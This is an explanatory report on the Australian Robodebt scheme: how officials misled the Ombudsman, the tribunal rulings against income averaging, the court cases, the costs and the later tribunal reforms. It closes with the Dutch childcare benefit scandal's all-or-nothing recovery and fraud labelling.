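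Wilson instead asked for new advice. An official, Emma Kate McGuirk, phoned Anne Pulford, a DSS lawyer. Pulford later recalled being told that the department needed a legal justification for acting on the income information it had. The same afternoon, Pulford told her supervisor that they could "make an argument to support the position discussed".

Two days later, McGuirk asked in writing whether DHS could average income as a last resort when the recipient had given no information about when it was earned. She did not mention that DHS had legal powers to obtain the records from employers. On 24 January Pulford answered yes, but warned that she was advising only in general terms, without knowing the source of the information. She reasoned that the information might cast enough doubt on past payments "to justify taking action". Her brief answer did not distinguish between enough doubt to justify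 an investigation and enough evidence to prove a debt.

DSS had made up its mind before the written advice arrived. A briefing prepared for its Secretary on 19 January, five days earlier, described senior staff as comfortable that the process was lawful. McGuirk testified that by then Pulford had told her informally what the advice would be.

### How DSS presented the two advices

On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked DSS for any legal advice, past or present, it had received about averaging. Some officials wanted to send only the new advice. Pulford had found the 2014 advice and thought the request covered both. Her branch manager agreed, and by 22 February the officials preparing the reply had accepted her view. Pulford also supplied a paragraph in which she argued that the two advices were consistent because only one assumed full information about a person's earnings.

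At 11 am on 23 February the draft reply still included both advices, but the version that DSS sent at 4.21 pm contained only the 2017 advice. Nobody could remember making the change. Wilson had approved the shorter version, and when investigators showed her the emails she conceded that she had probably removed the 2014 advice or told someone else to.

The omission lasted less than a week. DHS had already given the Ombudsman the February 2015 minute to Scott Morrison, which recorded DSS's view that the plan needed legislation. On 24 February the Ombudsman's office asked for the advice behind that view and any related documents.

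DSS replied on 1 March with both advices in a single document and an explanation of why they differed. DSS claimed that DHS had adjusted its plan in response to DSS's concerns, and that the 2014 advice concerned an earlier version that could use averaging even when other information was available. Neither claim was accurate. The plan that DSS lawyers considered in 2014 already gave people a chance to respond before DHS raised a debt, and used averaging if they did not. The lawyers' 2014 instructions would have shown this, but DSS did not send them.

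The explanation had become more certain as officials edited it. The first draft said it was unclear whether DSS had misunderstood the original plan or DHS had later changed it. Halbert, who had not worked on the negotiations after early February 2015, commented that she thought DHS had adjusted the process. A colleague rewrote her comment as a statement of fact. Wilson, who had been closely involved in 2015, asked only that "smoothing" be changed to "apportioning".

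Part of the confusion came from the false assurance that Mark Withnell of DHS had given DSS in February 2015. Murray Kimber, one of the officials he had misled, had thrown away his notebooks and wrote an account for Halbert's team largely from memory. He described a "revised" proposal that would not change how DHS assessed income. But the NACC found that by the time the Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015, Kimber and several other DSS officials knew that it still depended on averaging. In its view, they or people above them had come to accept DHS's argument that this was no different in principle from the earlier use of averaging as a last resort, or had at least stopped resisting it.

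### How the Ombudsman's report became a defence

DSS's explanation did not persuade the Ombudsman's lawyers. An appendix to a draft report, dated nine days after the DSS reply, described how the scheme averaged income and what was wrong with it. The appendix concluded that neither the legislation nor the official guide authorised this method. The Ombudsman's office removed the appendix before publication, and the NACC found no explanation for this.

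In its report, published on 10 April 2017, the Ombudsman's office said it was satisfied that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". This condition removed most of the value of the assurance. If DHS had only a person's annual income and divided it correctly by 26, the resulting debt could meet the condition even if the person owed nothing, as the false debt of A$2,925 in the earlier example would have.

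The NACC also says that the Ombudsman's report determined that the scheme was operating consistently with the law and policy, and that the scheme then resumed. The departments could now cite an independent body to support claims they had made to it themselves. In October 2017, the briefing for a new Secretary of DHS presented the Ombudsman's finding on accuracy as reassurance that the calculations matched the old manual process.

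Peter Hanks, a barrister, publicly criticised the report in July 2017 in the main lecture at a national conference on administrative law. He argued that averaging was inconsistent with social security law, that the Ombudsman had not questioned this, and that someone should test the scheme in the Federal Court. DHS had registered nine people for the conference, and Stipnieks emailed Musolino a commentary during the lecture. She summarised the criticisms for Campbell and observed that none were new. Musolino did not instruct her staff to examine whether Hanks was right. She testified that she relied on them to advise her if they thought it necessary.

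DSS misled the Ombudsman, but the appendix suggests that this alone does not explain why the scheme survived the investigation. The Ombudsman's lawyers reached the right conclusion despite the missing instructions and the misleading explanation, and their own office then left that conclusion out. The DSS reply may have contributed to that decision, but no evidence establishes that it did.

### The consultants' report that DHS paid for but did not receive

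While the Ombudsman was investigating, DHS hired the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) for A$853,859 before tax to review the scheme. Campbell, concerned about the scheme's targets and processes, had telephoned a PwC partner on 31 January. PwC's proposal included a question about the legal basis of DHS's compliance rules, but its work did not cover whether averaging produced accurate debts.

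By March DHS was mainly interested in money. PwC partner Shane West wrote that the department expected to fall well short of its savings targets and seemed "desperate to stem the bleeding". Golightly wanted to know how to raise more revenue in the following weeks. PwC helped DHS choose cases in which a debt was more likely, and prepared a presentation for the minister, which Golightly repeatedly revised. In late April West questioned how much his team was selling her message rather than presenting its own analysis.

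PwC's contract also required a written report. By 30 May the firm had a 106-page draft, in which it endorsed the intent of the scheme but concluded that DHS needed to redesign how the scheme was carried out and revise the expected savings. PwC completed the report but never delivered it. DHS still asked for the final invoice in June and paid it, bringing the total to about A$939,000 including tax. Neither organisation had a written record of why the report was not delivered.

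PwC had already given Tudge and Campbell its main recommendations in the presentation, so DHS still got some benefit from the work. But a finished report would have put on record that consultants thought the scheme needed a redesign. It might have embarrassed DHS without revealing that averaging was unlawful, since PwC was not examining that question.

### A new Secretary asks about the law

Renee Leon became Secretary of DHS in October 2017, after Campbell moved to DSS. In February 2018 Musolino sent her a message about a man who was seeking compensation and planned to speak to the media. DHS had used averages to demand A$9,342 from him in 2015, then reduced the debt to A$551.19 after a tribunal ruled in his favour. Leon wrote on the message, "Did we make an error?", and asked for the tribunal's decision.

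Musolino replied on 6 March that DHS had made no error, because it had used the information available at the time. She advised that averaging was "defensible and reasonable", though decisions based on it were easier to challenge than those based on actual earnings. She also pointed out that the Ombudsman had not called averaging unlawful. Stipnieks's branch had drafted this advice.

Leon asked again in April, after the law professor Terry Carney published an article questioning the scheme. Carney had ruled against averaged debts as a tribunal member. Leon recalled asking Musolino whether they were confident in the scheme's legal basis. Musolino said yes, and explained that under a long-standing principle of administrative law a decision-maker could rely on the best available evidence. Leon asked whether she was sure, and Musolino again said yes.

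Leon told the Royal Commission that she first learned of a possible legal problem from the article. The NACC did not accept this, because the tribunal decision she had received a month earlier depended on the same question. Leon did more to test the legal position than her predecessor is known to have done, but she asked the office that had been defending averaging for over a year, and an outside opinion would have been a better test.

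### The findings against four officials

In April 2024, a deputy commissioner decided that the NACC would not investigate any of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it. After complaints, the Inspector who oversees the NACC found that its Commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The Inspector classed this as "officer misconduct" resulting from a mistake of law or fact, and recommended that someone else reconsider the referrals. Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, did so and decided in February 2025 that the NACC should investigate all six. A different deputy commissioner led the investigation without the Commissioner's involvement and heard the evidence in private.

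Four of the six referrals concerned events in 2017 and 2018. The table sets out what each inquiry found about them.

| Official | Royal Commission, 2023 | NACC, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serena Wilson, DSS | Knowingly acted in a way that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect | Serious corrupt conduct: intentionally misled the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, DSS | The same finding as for Wilson | No corrupt conduct |
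| Annette Musolino, DHS | Dishonestly failed to advise in 2017 that averaging was unlawful, and dishonestly overstated the case for it to Leon in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, DHS | Stopped work on legal advice in January 2017 and told PwC not to deliver its report, in both cases to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |

The NACC rejected part of the case against Wilson. It did not think she had misled anyone on 16 January, because the meeting that day was only to settle the scope of the investigation. It was also not satisfied that she had deliberately held back the lawyers' instructions from 2014. Lawyers in both departments had seen the matter and had not suggested sending the instructions, so she might not have considered them relevant.

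The explanation of 1 March was different because Wilson knew from her own experience that it was misleading. She had accepted in 2015 that the plan needed no legislation because she believed DHS had dropped averaging. The reply she approved gave almost the opposite reason, that DSS had come to understand how a revised form of averaging could comply with the law. The NACC did not accept that a senior official would have approved such a reply without reading and understanding it.

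Halbert did not know what Wilson knew about the 2015 negotiations. She had asked colleagues how DSS came to drop its objections, and one of those most closely involved told her he could not remember. Her comment on the draft was wrong, but it could have been an honest misreading of Kimber's email and the other records she had.

The Royal Commission concluded that Musolino invented the legal principle she cited to Leon. Musolino accepted that she had probably said what Leon remembered, but insisted she had believed it. The advice that Stipnieks's branch drafted in March 2018 at least shows that Musolino was not alone in defending averaging.

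The evidence about Campbell and the legal advice depended partly on a conversation on 10 January 2017, when she returned from leave. Jackson recalled telling her that he had asked Golightly about the legal authority for averaging. Campbell denied it. PwC gave the NACC eight documents about the consultants' report, none of which recorded an instruction from DHS to leave the report unfinished.

The Royal Commission proposed that officials be legally required to help the Ombudsman, that a log be kept of the Ombudsman's communications with departments, and that departments' legal divisions oversee their replies. According to the NACC, the government has since implemented the recommendations on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman. Legal oversight might have mattered on 23 February 2017, when DSS ignored its lawyers' view that the Ombudsman's request covered both advices. But none of the three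 measures would have required the Ombudsman to publish what his own lawyers had concluded.

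## Tribunal rulings, court cases and the end of Robodebt

People who disputed a Robodebt could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT). From 2016, its members repeatedly ruled that averaging did not prove the debt. DHS accepted each ruling but kept using averaging to raise debts against other people. It stopped relying solely on averaging only in November 2019, days before the Federal Court made public orders against it.

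### The two tiers of the AAT

Recipients had to ask DHS to review its own decision before they could go to the AAT, which heard welfare cases in two tiers. The judge Emilios Kyrou (2024) described both tiers in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. In the first, a tribunal member questioned the applicant in private, normally with nobody from the department present, and the AAT did not publish the decision. Either side could then ask the second tier to consider the case afresh. Both sides had to attend and argue their case in the second tier, and the AAT usually published the decision.

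The first tier was meant to be quick and informal. According to the Administrative Review Council's *Social security inquiry Issues Paper*, legal assistance groups saw the department's absence from hearings as an advantage for people who had no lawyer or had previously had bad experiences with the benefits agency. But without the department there, probably nobody at a hearing knew what other tribunal members had decided about averaging.

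Between 2016 and 2022, first-tier members made 431 decisions in which they were not satisfied that a debt was accurate because DHS had used averaging to calculate some or all of it. In about 114 others, they accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. These decisions do not amount to an opposing legal view. The Canberra Times reported the Royal Commission's finding that, unlike the best-known ruling against averaging, they did not consider the laws and legal principles that might make it unlawful.

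Terry Carney, the law professor and tribunal member who made that ruling, gives lower numbers, with 220 rulings in an article for the University of Sydney and "roughly 210" in a later piece. The difference from the Royal Commission's 431 is probably one of definition. Carney counts rulings that invalidated Robodebts, whereas the 431 include every decision in which a member doubted the calculation because of averaging. Only some of the 431 held that such debts were unlawful.

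On either count, very few recipients reached the AAT. Carney puts the total at 794,000 debts against about 526,000 people, and calculates that the AAT dealt with about five in every 10,000 debts.

### Carney's ruling of March 2017

Carney had sat on the AAT and its predecessor for nearly 40 years and had overseen the writing of the Social Security Act 1991, the law DHS was applying. When a Robodebt case came before him in early 2017, he used a power to require the department to answer particular questions of law. He also invited it to the hearing.

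DHS did not attend and sent written submissions instead. Kyrou notes that these left two of Carney's questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. DHS was poorly placed to answer because only two months earlier it had abandoned its plan to get outside legal advice on averaging.

Carney set the department's decision aside. He held that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a legal debt, so the method was unlawful. He later set out the argument publicly in *Robo-Debt Illegality* (Carney, 2018). Under the Act, a debt exists only if a provision creates it, and no provision turns a mismatch with tax data into a debt. The department therefore has to show that it paid someone more than they were entitled to.

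Because the Act sets entitlements fortnight by fortnight, Carney compared averaging to dividing a year's rainfall by 26 to find how much fell in a particular fortnight. In the lawyers' magazine LSJ in 2019, he identified another source of error. People could carry forward any unused earnings allowance and set it against income in a later fortnight, so a correct calculation depended on the order in which they had earned the money.

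The next step concerned the burden of proof. In *McDonald* (1984), the Full Federal Court had held that the department must produce enough evidence of an overpayment, or there is no debt. Carney added that an allegation as serious as a debt calls for stronger evidence under the principle from *Briginshaw*, in which the High Court warned against relying on "inexact proofs" and "indirect inferences".

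The central dispute was over what DHS could do when a recipient did not reply. The department argued that people had ample opportunity to correct the figures. Carney answered that recipients had nothing to disprove until the department had established a debt. In 2018, Annette Musolino, the chief counsel of DHS, advised her Secretary that a decision-maker could rely on the best available evidence. Carney's argument undermines that advice too. If an annual total was the best evidence DHS had, that was often because it had not used its powers to get pay records.

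Carney ruled the same way four more times in 2017. That September he learned by email that the government was not renewing his appointment. The Royal Commission heard that others had also lost or changed jobs after raising concerns about Robodebt, but Holmes did not think there was enough evidence to infer that anyone had tried to prevent scrutiny.

### How losing without appealing protected the scheme

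DHS lawyers reviewed the first-tier rulings against averaging and found no error of law, so the department had no grounds to challenge them. Carney wrote in LSJ that it had never appealed one to the second tier. The lawyers' conclusion gave DHS good reason to stop averaging, but the department rejected the rulings' reasoning and carried on because not every AAT member had ruled against the practice.

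When DHS lost a case and did not appeal, it gave up only that one debt, usually a few thousand dollars, and could keep using the method on everyone else. An appeal might have led to a published decision that lawyers, journalists and other recipients could use. A May 2018 internal recommendation against appealing gave this as a reason, warning that an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach.

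Government agencies in Australia must act as "model litigants", which includes drawing a tribunal's attention to relevant arguments on the other side. The Royal Commission found that DHS should have told the AAT about Carney's ruling in later cases but did not. Applicants could not do so themselves because they had no access to the rulings. Many recipients assumed the department was right and paid. They might have acted differently if they had known the AAT was setting such debts aside.

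American lawyers use the term "administrative non-acquiescence" for an agency obeying a ruling in the individual case without changing the underlying policy. Carney thought that DHS had adopted this practice deliberately. The recommendation of May 2018 is strong evidence of intent in one case, and the lack of any appeals is consistent with his view.

Disorganisation also played a part. The Royal Commission found that neither DHS nor DSS had a system for reviewing AAT decisions, identifying the legal principles in them or passing significant cases to senior officers. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) covered the testimony of the manager of DHS's appeals branch, who had not read the ruling or the 2014 legal advice against averaging. She told the inquiry that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 AAT decisions a year. But somebody in the department had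 read the Robodebt rulings, because its lawyers were advising on whether to appeal against them.

The lawyers knew about the AAT rulings against averaging, but the Royal Commission found that nobody had told the Secretary, who by law had to have due regard to relevant AAT decisions. Renee Leon saw one ruling in March 2018 only because she asked for it, and she would have had no way of knowing from it that there were many more.

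The AAT shares some of the responsibility. It could have published selected decisions with names removed, and the Royal Commission found no discernible reason why it had not published those that raised significant points of law. Carney blamed the AAT's leadership for part of this failure. His first ruling came about a month before the Ombudsman published a report that DHS later cited in its defence.

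Recipients who won had no reason to go further, which made it harder to find a test case. Courts generally expect people to exhaust their administrative appeals first, and few did, because the first tier rarely upheld a Robodebt once someone challenged it. Carney also criticised legal aid commissions and law firms that do free work for not being more active. Welfare rights groups had the expertise, but a public campaign could have put their casework funding at risk.

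After leaving the AAT, Carney could criticise the scheme openly. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that his 2018 journal article and another AAT ruling against averaging led DSS to seek advice from the law firm Clayton Utz, whose August 2018 draft also went against averaging. Holmes thought this draft should have led the government to suspend averaging, or at least to consult the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser outside politics, straight away, but DSS did neither.

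### The court cases of 2019

In February 2019 Madeleine Masterton, with support from Victoria's legal aid commission, challenged her Robodebt in the Federal Court. The next month government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish the debt in her case. In May, as the hearing approached, the government cancelled the debt.

Courts usually decline to answer legal questions that no longer affect anyone in the case, so once Masterton owed nothing, the government could argue that the court had nothing left to decide. Carney calls this "gaming". Cancelling the debt was the right result for Masterton, since the government could not prove the debt, but other averaged debts had the same weakness, and DHS continued to raise them.

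DHS had raised 409,572 Robodebts by October 2018 and 500,281 by March 2019, according to figures Carney collected in LSJ. That is an increase of about 90,000 in five months, though not all of these debts relied on averaging. At the same pace, DHS would have raised more than 100,000 further debts during the delay between the cancellation of Masterton's debt and the November announcement.

Deanna Amato brought the second test case. The government reduced her debt to zero as well, but according to Carney's account for the University of Sydney, it refused to pay interest on the money it had taken and now had to return. The case could continue because the interest was still in dispute.

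In September the Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not prove a debt. About eight weeks later, on 19 November, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on that basis. On 27 November the Federal Court made orders in Amato's case that both sides had agreed to, including a declaration that the demand for payment was not valid. Because the government had conceded the point, the court did not hold a contested trial or write a long judgment on the legality of the scheme.

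Stuart Robert, the responsible minister from May 2019, publicly defended the accuracy of the debts. *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that Robert had cited statistics "which he knew could not be right". The Commission did not accept that a minister's duty to support government policy excused this.

### Why a court case succeeded where private rulings had not

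The 2019 Federal Court cases raised much the same legal question that Carney had put to DHS two years earlier. In the AAT, the department could leave the question unanswered, lose, and treat the ruling as one member's opinion. The Federal Court required it to defend its position against opposing lawyers, and a ruling there on what the Act required would have carried authority in other cases. The government needed lawyers willing to argue in open court that averaging was lawful, but by September its own lawyers had advised that the averages could not prove the debts.

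Publicity mattered too, but public criticism alone had not stopped the scheme. In 2017 the journalist Peter Martin and the barrister Peter Hanks both explained what was wrong with averaging, but DHS kept using it. In 2019 the government faced a public ruling from a body that it could not ignore.

The court's orders did not themselves end the practice, since the minister's announcement came eight days earlier. The prospect of losing in court and the Solicitor-General's advice more likely led to the decision. The government could have asked for that advice in 2017 without waiting for anyone to sue.

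In his 2021 judgment on the class action, *Prygodicz*, Justice Murphy said the government could have prevented the hardship by heeding the AAT's decisions or, if it disagreed with them, by appealing so that a court could settle the law (quoted in the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review*, 2024).

### Refunds, compensation and the final cost

In 2020 the government decided to reduce averaged debts to zero and refund what people had paid. The first class action was named after Katherine Prygodicz, whom the government had twice pursued for more than A$14,000. It added some compensation, but according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, 54% of recipients got less than A$300 and a quarter got less than A$50.

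After the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence about what officials knew, the class members' lawyers sought further compensation. The resulting settlement, in a case known as *Knox*, was A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 for each of about 125,000 claimants, though individual payments will differ. In September 2026, AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the government would introduce a bill to exempt the payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits. Without the second exemption, the compensation could have reduced some people's current benefits. The government planned to pay the money by the end of 2026.

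The scheme appeared to make money until refunds removed almost all of the recoveries. In *A failure of artificial intelligence*, Graycar and Masters cite Services Australia's own figures for 2016 to 2019, which show recoveries of A$785 million and costs of A$606 million. The A$179 million surplus was real only if people had owed the money.

The table compares the forecasts with the later results. The savings and cost totals come from the Royal Commission, as reported in AAP's *Robodebt royal commission report to be handed down*, and the cost of the inquiry comes from Money magazine.

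| Item | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Savings forecast in 2015 | A$1.7 billion | The whole budget package that contained Robodebt, over five years |
| Total savings forecast | A$4.7 billion | What the government eventually expected from the scheme |
| Savings achieved | A$406 million | What the scheme delivered, before subtracting its costs |
| Cost to agencies | A$971 million | Spending by government agencies on the scheme |
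| Refunds | A$746 million | Money returned to people who had paid |
| Compensation | A$587 million | A$112 million from the first settlement and A$475 million from the second |
| Royal Commission | A$30 million | The inquiry |

The two forecasts differ partly because the scheme expanded. According to Carney in LSJ, the government greatly increased the expected revenue just before the 2016 election, when the budget had deteriorated.

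Robodebt cost agencies A$565 million more than it saved. Compensation and the inquiry bring the net loss to about A$1.18 billion. Refunds should not be added to this loss, because the government was returning money it should never have taken.

News reports often put the first settlement at A$1.2 billion. That figure includes refunds and cancelled debts as well as the A$112 million in compensation, so adding it to the other totals would count some of the money twice.

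### Reforms in the new tribunal

In October 2024 the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the AAT, with Kyrou as its president. Its founding law includes several changes that parliament made in response to Robodebt. The tribunal must now publish any decision, including those at the first tier, that the president considers to involve a significant conclusion of law or have significant implications for government policy or administration.

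Senior members must also look out for systemic issues, such as an agency repeatedly misapplying the law, and report them to the president. The president informs the responsible minister, the agency and the Administrative Review Council, and the agency then has three months to tell the Council what it is doing about the problem. The Council, which monitors the whole system of administrative law, had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, just as Robodebt was beginning.

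The president can refer important cases to a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, including the president or a deputy president. Most tribunal members must consider the panel's guidance in similar cases but do not have to follow it. The tribunal can also order a department to attend a first-tier hearing, which Carney could not do in 2017.

In his 2024 speech, before the law passed, Kyrou argued that under these rules the tribunal would have taken steps against Robodebt by March 2017. A senior member would have alerted the president to Carney's ruling. The president could then have sent the next similar case to the panel, and the tribunal would have had to publish the panel's decision. Kyrou acknowledged that DHS could have settled that case to avoid a decision, but the president could have informed ministers and the Council at the same time.

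His argument depends on people noticing the problem and choosing to act. The AAT had the power to publish Carney's ruling but did not use it. The new duty to publish is stronger, but the president still decides which rulings are significant. The tribunal finalises over 65,000 cases a year, so the president relies on members and staff to point out the significant ones.

Parliament also changed the bill after Kyrou's speech, and the Administrative Review Council has questioned how well some of the final rules work. Parties to a social security case cannot ask for a referral to the panel, which leaves the decision to the president. The department still does not take part in first-tier hearings by default, and when it does not take part, it has a narrower duty to help the tribunal than it had under the old law. The Royal Commission criticised DHS under the broader duty for keeping quiet about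 Carney's ruling.

The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia and DSS each set up a system for alerting senior officials to significant rulings. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined four agencies in 2024, only two could show an agency-wide approach to learning from tribunal decisions, and Services Australia was not one of the two.

### How the reforms have worked since 2024

*Identifying and notifying systemic issues* (Kyrou, 2026) describes the two notices of systemic issues that the president had issued by July 2026. The first concerned income apportionment, which the government used until December 2020 to spread earnings across benefit fortnights. This method was different from Robodebt's averaging. In August 2024, shortly before it was abolished, the AAT rejected DSS's interpretation of the law on apportionment. DSS announced that it would continue to apply its own interpretation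 while an appeal was under way.

This resembled what DHS had done with the Robodebt rulings, but DSS stated its disagreement openly and the courts could settle the question. In 2026 the High Court upheld DSS's interpretation. An agency can therefore have good reason not to accept a tribunal's view of the law as final, but this leaves the problem of how to handle other people's cases in the meantime. The Council decided not to hold an inquiry, but in June 2026 it published guidance for agencies on implementing court and tribunal decisions.

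The second notice is a closer test because it concerns an automated process for collecting debts. When people owe money for family benefits, the tax office takes it out of their tax refunds. In *Notice of Systemic Issue No 1 of 2025* (Kyrou, 2025), the president warned that this could cause severe hardship. The system makes the deduction without considering a person's circumstances, even if they have already agreed to a repayment plan. The tax office's notices do not explain how to challenge the deduction, and the agencies maintained that the deduction was not a decision the tribunal could review.

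A member of the tribunal's registry staff had spotted the pattern in incoming cases. McNair, one of the people affected, represented herself and continued her application after getting her refund so that others would not face the same difficulties. Accountants Daily's *Taxpayer's fight with the ATO highlights systemic issues with automated offsets* reported that the tribunal dismissed her application because it had no power to review the deduction. Under the new rules, her case could still contribute to a public warning.

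The problem persisted after the warning. The tax office responded in September 2025 that it had been working with other agencies on the issue since May 2024 (ATO, 2025). The Administrative Review Council decided in November 2025 to hold an inquiry. Eight months later, it was still developing its recommendations, while a bill before parliament sought to address parts of the problem (*Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026*, 2026).

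## How Dutch childcare benefit rules turned small errors into large debts

The largest Dutch debts arose because the tax authority could take away a parent's childcare benefit for the entire year if payment or proof was incomplete, even if the parent had used the childcare and paid almost the whole bill. Robodebt, by contrast, created false debts by misstating when people had earned their wages.

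### Advances, agencies and late checks

Parents could claim childcare benefit if they were working, studying, or following a course to find work or integrate into Dutch society. The amount depended on their income and the cost of childcare, and they paid the rest of that cost as an "own contribution". The tax authority paid the benefit during the year as an advance, based on parents' estimates, and settled the final amount in a later year.

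Under this design, parents often had to repay benefits even when they had done nothing wrong. Maaike van Tuyll, a former childcare director at the Ministry of Social Affairs, told the 2020 committee of the Dutch House of Representatives that a parent who misjudged the hours of care by half an hour a day could owe up to €1,200 by the end of the year. About 15% of parents faced high repayments despite meeting every condition. Lodewijk Asscher, the minister responsible for childcare until 2017, estimated that at least 90% of recoveries involved people who had broken no rules.

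These ordinary corrections made the unjust ones harder to notice. Tamara van Ark, who took over childcare policy in October 2017, saw that the tax authority was recovering many benefits, some of them large, but regarded this as a normal part of a system that paid benefits in advance.

Politicians wanted the benefits system introduced quickly, and the tax authority's computer system for it was inadequate until 2011. Staff could check claims only afterwards, sometimes up to five years later.

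Parents who used a childminder had to go through a childminding agency. They signed a contract with the agency and paid it, and the agency passed on the childminder's fee, according to *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("No power play but fair play"), the National Ombudsman's report on the CAF 11 case (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017). To keep the benefit, parents had to produce timesheets, invoices and proof that they had paid every invoice.

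Parents depended on records that other people kept. Under the law, parents bore the risk if the agency or the childminder made a mistake, according to *Omzien in verwondering* (2019), the interim report of the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, a government-appointed advisory committee led by J.P.H. Donner.

Some agencies told parents that they did not have to pay their own contribution. In November 2010, after irregularities at an agency called De Appelbloesem, parliament asked the government to recover the money from fraudulent agencies instead of from parents who had acted in good faith. Ministers replied in January 2011 that parents were responsible for their own applications and could take the agency to court, although De Appelbloesem had gone bankrupt six months earlier.

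### The reading of the law behind all-or-nothing recovery

All-or-nothing recovery of childcare benefit rested on two laws. The Childcare Act made the benefit depend on parents' means and childcare costs. It set conditions, such as having a written agreement, but did not state that a parent who fell slightly short of them should lose the whole benefit. The General Act on Means-Tested Benefits governed payment and recovery. Under section 26, if the tax authority revised an advance and found that it had paid too much, the recipient owed the whole excess.

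The tax authority held that parents who could not prove they had paid the full cost of childcare had no right to any benefit, so it set their benefit for the year at zero. Every advance for that year then became an overpayment, and section 26 required the parents to repay all of it.

Because of Section 26, officials believed they could not reduce a debt once they had calculated it. But the practice of cutting the benefit to zero over a small unpaid amount came from a strict reading of the Childcare Act. The tax authority chose this reading in 2009, although the State Advocate had outlined a milder one, and the highest court upheld it until October 2019.

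Parliament was responsible for the lack of an exception for extreme cases. In 2004 the Council of State, as adviser on legislation, had recommended a hardship clause that would let the tax authority depart from the rules in such cases. The government refused because it wanted the authority to process a huge number of payments mechanically, without exceptions. Members of parliament drafted an amendment to add such a clause but never put it to a vote.

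The tax authority first applied the strict approach to parents who had not paid their own contribution, then extended it to paperwork errors. If a contract left out the hourly price, the number of hours or the duration, the authority treated it as no contract. It also required the signatures of the parent, the childminder and the agency, although the Donner committee noted that the letter of the law did not. Parents who paid their contribution late could lose as much as those who never paid. One parent who did not pay their contributions for 2008 and 2009 until 2013 lost the benefit for both years.

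The rule could also treat families differently when they had paid and received the same amounts. If a childminder returned the parent's own contribution under a gift agreement made beforehand, the parent kept the benefit. A parent who received the same free childcare without such an agreement could have to repay the whole year's benefit.

### A worked example

Suppose a year of childcare costs €10,000 and the parent is entitled to a benefit of €9,000. The parent must pay the remaining €1,000, called the own contribution. The parent spends all of the benefit on childcare but pays only €800 of the own contribution, so the childcare agency receives €9,800 and is still owed €200.

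| Approach | Benefit for the year | Parent must repay |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing recovery | Nil | €9,000 |
| Recovering only the unpaid own contribution | €8,800 | €200 |
| Proportionate benefit, 90% of the €9,800 actually paid | €8,820 | €180 |

Frans Weekers, the state secretary for Finance who oversaw the tax authority, briefly favoured the second approach in late 2012. The government adopted the third in December 2019.

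Under the proportionate approach, the debt is 90% of the unpaid €200, so it grows with the shortfall. Under all-or-nothing recovery, the parent owes €9,000 whether €200 or the full €1,000 is unpaid. After repaying that debt, a parent who was €200 short has paid €9,800 for childcare that the state had agreed to subsidise, and the state has paid nothing.

The practice was also harshest on the poorest parents, because they received larger benefits and so had more to repay. A better-off parent with the same childcare bill and the same €200 shortfall, but a benefit of only €4,000, would owe €4,000.

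The tax authority did overlook rounding differences, but it refused to set a general threshold, such as accepting a claim once a parent had paid 95% of the costs. It thought any percentage would be arbitrary and parents might adjust their payments to it. In one real case, it set a year's benefit at zero although the parent had proved paying all but €115.44 of €11,891. The Council of State overturned that decision in April 2019 because the gap was only about 1% of the costs and the parent had paid regularly. The parent in the example had paid 98%, leaving a gap proportionally twice as large, so even that ruling might not have protected them.

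### The "intent or gross negligence" label

People who had to repay a benefit could normally ask for a personal repayment plan with monthly payments they could afford. After two years they could stop paying, although the tax authority could deduct any remaining debt from their benefits and tax refunds for another three years.

The tax authority refused such a plan if it thought the debt had probably resulted from "intent or gross negligence". The parent in the example would then have to repay the debt in the standard 24 monthly instalments of €375, whatever their income. If a parent fell behind, the authority could seize their car or force the sale of their home, and there was generally no time limit on collection. Parents given this label could also be shut out of debt counselling, and other organisations treated them as fraudsters.

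Officials used the label freely. According to memos that the state secretary for Finance received in late 2019, they had rejected about two-thirds of requests for personal plans on this ground, in many cases without a second official reviewing the decision. A common reason was that a parent had reported the end of the childcare late.

A large debt could itself lead to a parent being labelled grossly negligent. A memo from February 2016 proposed applying this label automatically, without any check, to parents who owed more than €3,000 in childcare benefit, in order to clear 7,000 requests for repayment plans quickly. The 2020 committee did not know whether the tax authority had done this, but a later memo confirmed that it used some financial threshold. Under a €3,000 threshold, the parent in the example would have been labelled grossly negligent with the €9,000 debt from all-or-nothing recovery,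 but not with the €180 debt from a proportionate approach.

The tax authority labelled people as deliberate fraudsters when they asked for a repayment plan, which came at a later stage than the risk-detection algorithm. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) estimated that the authority wrongly labelled 26,000 people this way, but overstated the algorithm's role by describing the authority's policy as based on it.

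### The hunt for fraud after 2013

The government had already promised in 2010 to recover all wrongly paid benefits. Political pressure rose sharply in the spring of 2013, when the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to obtain housing and healthcare benefits. The case did not involve childcare benefit, but the same department paid all three benefits, and the government tightened checks on all of them.

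Weekers visited the department and told staff that enough was enough. He promised parliament more checks before payment and acknowledged that honest applicants might have to wait longer for their money. In June the cabinet set up a ministerial committee on fraud, chaired by Prime Minister Mark Rutte. His officials advised him to tell other ministers that "everything, but everything" must be done to limit fraud.

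In a letter to parliament at the end of 2013, the ministerial committee softened its tone, distinguishing deliberate fraud from unintentional errors and calling for proportionate action. The committee never specifically discussed the tax authority's methods and had almost no influence on them. Rutte testified that its emphasis on fraud might nevertheless have made staff feel they could cross boundaries. The 2024 inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives also blamed members of parliament and journalists for driving the tougher policy.

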